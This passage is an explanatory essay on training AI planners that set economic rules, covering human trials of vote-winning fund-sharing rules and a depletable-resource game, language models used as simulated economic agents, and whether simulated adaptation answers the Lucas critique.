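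The trial was small, and the researchers dropped the 14 games with total income below 1,000 coins because some players had lost their connection or never moved. But a tax that discourages work also lowers income, so excluding low-income games could remove some of the evidence against a bad tax.

Participants also behaved in ways that the simulated workers had not learned, such as blocking other players' access to resources or trapping them in corners, so the planner had never trained against this behaviour. The researchers attribute it partly to the lack of trade and partly to a common belief that keeping others away from resources is a good strategy.

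### Planners trained on imitations of people

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on neural networks that imitated human players. They used the shared-fund game described earlier, in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three each received between 2 and 10.

They first trained the networks to imitate people, using records of play under various rules. The planner then learned a rule that would win the imitation players' votes against a rival rule. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a bonus game. Each rule's chance of being used in that game equalled its share of the votes, so players had no reason to vote tactically.

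| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66% of 776 |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 61% of 740 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of own coins contributed | 55% of 1,744 |
| Rule learned from players that maximise their own return | 57% of 736 |
| Decisions by human referees | 62% of 244 |

The fourth comparison matters most for two-level training because its two planners differed only in whether they trained on reward-maximising or human-like simulated players. The planner trained on reward-maximising players learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who were the majority. When it was used with people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the poorer players, ended up with less.

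But when all four people started with the same number of coins, the two rules did equally well, with 48 per cent of 148 votes going to the one learned from human data. Reward-maximising followers were therefore a good enough model of people in the equal game but not in the unequal ones. The experiment doesn't show which part of human behaviour caused the difference.

The learned rule's margins were modest, and it did not win everywhere. In the most unequal games, it got 47 per cent of the votes against the rule that pays according to the fraction contributed, a shortfall that could easily be due to chance. Participants came from the UK and the US. They learned each rule by playing under it and might have reacted differently to a written explanation. A planner that maximises votes can also favour a majority at a minority's expense.

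### A resource that can run out

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a planner whose decisions affected how much there would be to share later. The planner starts with a pool of 200 units and allocates some of it to four players each round. Players keep what they want and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent before going back into the pool. If the pool reaches zero, the game ends. The planner's objective is to maximise the total amount players keep.

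The researchers again trained the planner on imitations of people. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule. Under the learned rule, players kept about two and a half times as much as under the best of the three simple rules, which allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.)

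Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing got nothing from then on. The learned rule usually excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

The researchers used these observations to write a simple rule that people could understand. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight on equal shares of

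(*R*/200)²²,

where *R* is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 when it is 95 per cent full, and only 0.10 when it is 90 per cent full. In a second experiment, this rule and the learned one produced similar amounts, and the simple rule was more equal.

They then retrained the planner on imitations trained on data that included 453 more groups. In a third experiment, the new planner produced more than the simple rule, but again with more inequality. Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again. But the instructions explained how the simple rule worked and gave only the goal of the learned rule, so players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them.

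A fourth experiment tested whether the planner depended on players being inexperienced. Groups played three games in a row, and the amount they kept grew from the first game to the third under the learned rule but fell under the proportional rule. This is the human counterpart of training followers further under a frozen policy, though three games give players much less experience than a taxpayer has.

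In total, 4,952 people took part, all from the UK or the US. The researchers excluded the roughly 10 per cent of games in which someone dropped out. They caution that the principles may not carry over to more complex, natural settings.

### Moving between language models

Human trials are expensive, so some researchers use language models as followers. If models respond differently to the same rules, a planner trained with one may do badly with another.

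*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran the same bidding task 30 times with each of two models, under rules meant to make honest bidding the best choice. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Both models still reached the efficient outcome in all 30 runs, so checking only the outcome would have missed the difference in bidding. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less honest than it was because the program read the first number in its answer instead of its bid.

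Results depend more on the model under some rules than under others. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) measured the share of possible gains from trade that models achieved in several kinds of market. In a call market, which collects all bids and offers and clears them together, Gemini and two versions of GPT-5 all achieved more than 90 per cent. In a continuous double auction, where traders can make a deal at any time, Gemini achieved only 35.2 per cent. A planner that can choose its rules may therefore do better with rules that leave less to the follower.

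Entire simulated economies also change with the language model. *Shachi* (2025) reran an economy of 100 agents, with taxes and interest rates set by fixed rules, and found that different models produced different overall behaviour. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town of 100 agents who earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. Changing the model affected every outcome they measured, but deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any.

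Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents. Much later in the simulation, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. A planner trained in this town would learn that cash payments hardly increase spending, which would be a serious mistake if real residents spent more of the money.

These four studies changed the model while the rules stayed the same. The direct test would be to train a planner on one model and measure its regret with another, which none of them did. *A Stackelberg Framework* comes closer. Its planner sets a quality target and a cost subsidy for a language-model agent, which then decides how much context and how many tools to use. The planner learned against a model of the agent, and the developer then adjusted it using calls to a real language model. Over 300 test turns, the adjusted planner used 17.4 per cent fewer tokens than a cautious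 baseline, with no significant difference in quality.

The same report includes a proof that if the simulator's estimate of the planner's reward after followers respond is off by at most *d* for every policy, moving to the real environment adds at most 2*d* to the planner's regret. If *d* is 0.01 in the tax example, a rate with no regret in simulation could have a regret of up to 0.02 in reality, so it could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. The report gives no estimate of *d* for its own system and includes a warning that a model update could change how the agent responds.

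### Whether simulated adaptation answers the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework avoids the Lucas critique, which is partly right because their workers change their hours when the tax changes. Zheng and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning makes the workers behave rationally, so the researcher doesn't have to choose rules for them.

But the planner can still be wrong about how much workers will change their hours. Suppose it learns the correct rate of 0.5 for the original worker, with no regret on either side, and then applies that rate to the worker with an elasticity of 0.5. It collects 0.354, while that worker's best rate would collect 0.385. The regret of 0.031 is larger than the 0.019 the other planner lost by not waiting long enough. Further training in the original simulation would not reveal this loss. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster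 and colleagues (2025) note that the best tax can range from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on how strongly the designer assumes people respond.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) similarly argues that language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new policy instead of following fixed rules. It acknowledges that a model that represents people poorly may produce caricatures of them. A model that can reason about a policy may also lack human preferences. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model agents are less averse to losses than people are and give less weight to future rewards. A planner trained on such impatient followers might not delay its reactions long enough to stop patient people from misleading it.

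The experiments with people support the objection, since followers that adapted by maximising their own return still misled the planner in Koster and colleagues' unequal games. Imitation players did better there, even though they copy past behaviour, which Lucas warned against. In the 2025 experiments, imitation players also predicted how people would respond to the simple rule before anyone had played under it. But that rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the training data already covered many such mixtures, so the experiments didn't test those predictions on a large change in policy.

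Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which a planner needs a good model of how people respond to its policy, but nobody can collect data on those responses until the policy exists. Models that imitate observed behavior can also miss sudden shifts, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people own telephones. Estimating people's preferences and simulating their best responses could predict such a shift, but those preferences are hard to estimate because people rarely show how they would behave far from their usual situation.

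One remedy is to alternate between simulation and people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a project in which researchers started with a random rule for dividing the shared fund, trained imitations on how people played and voted, and used those imitations to design the next rule. After about seven rounds, people preferred the result to strong rules that researchers had designed. Each round collects data under the rule the planner intends to improve, which reduces the gap between simulated and real responses. But participants who know that their behaviour will shape the next rule may try to influence it, like the worker who hid what an hour was worth to get a lower tax.
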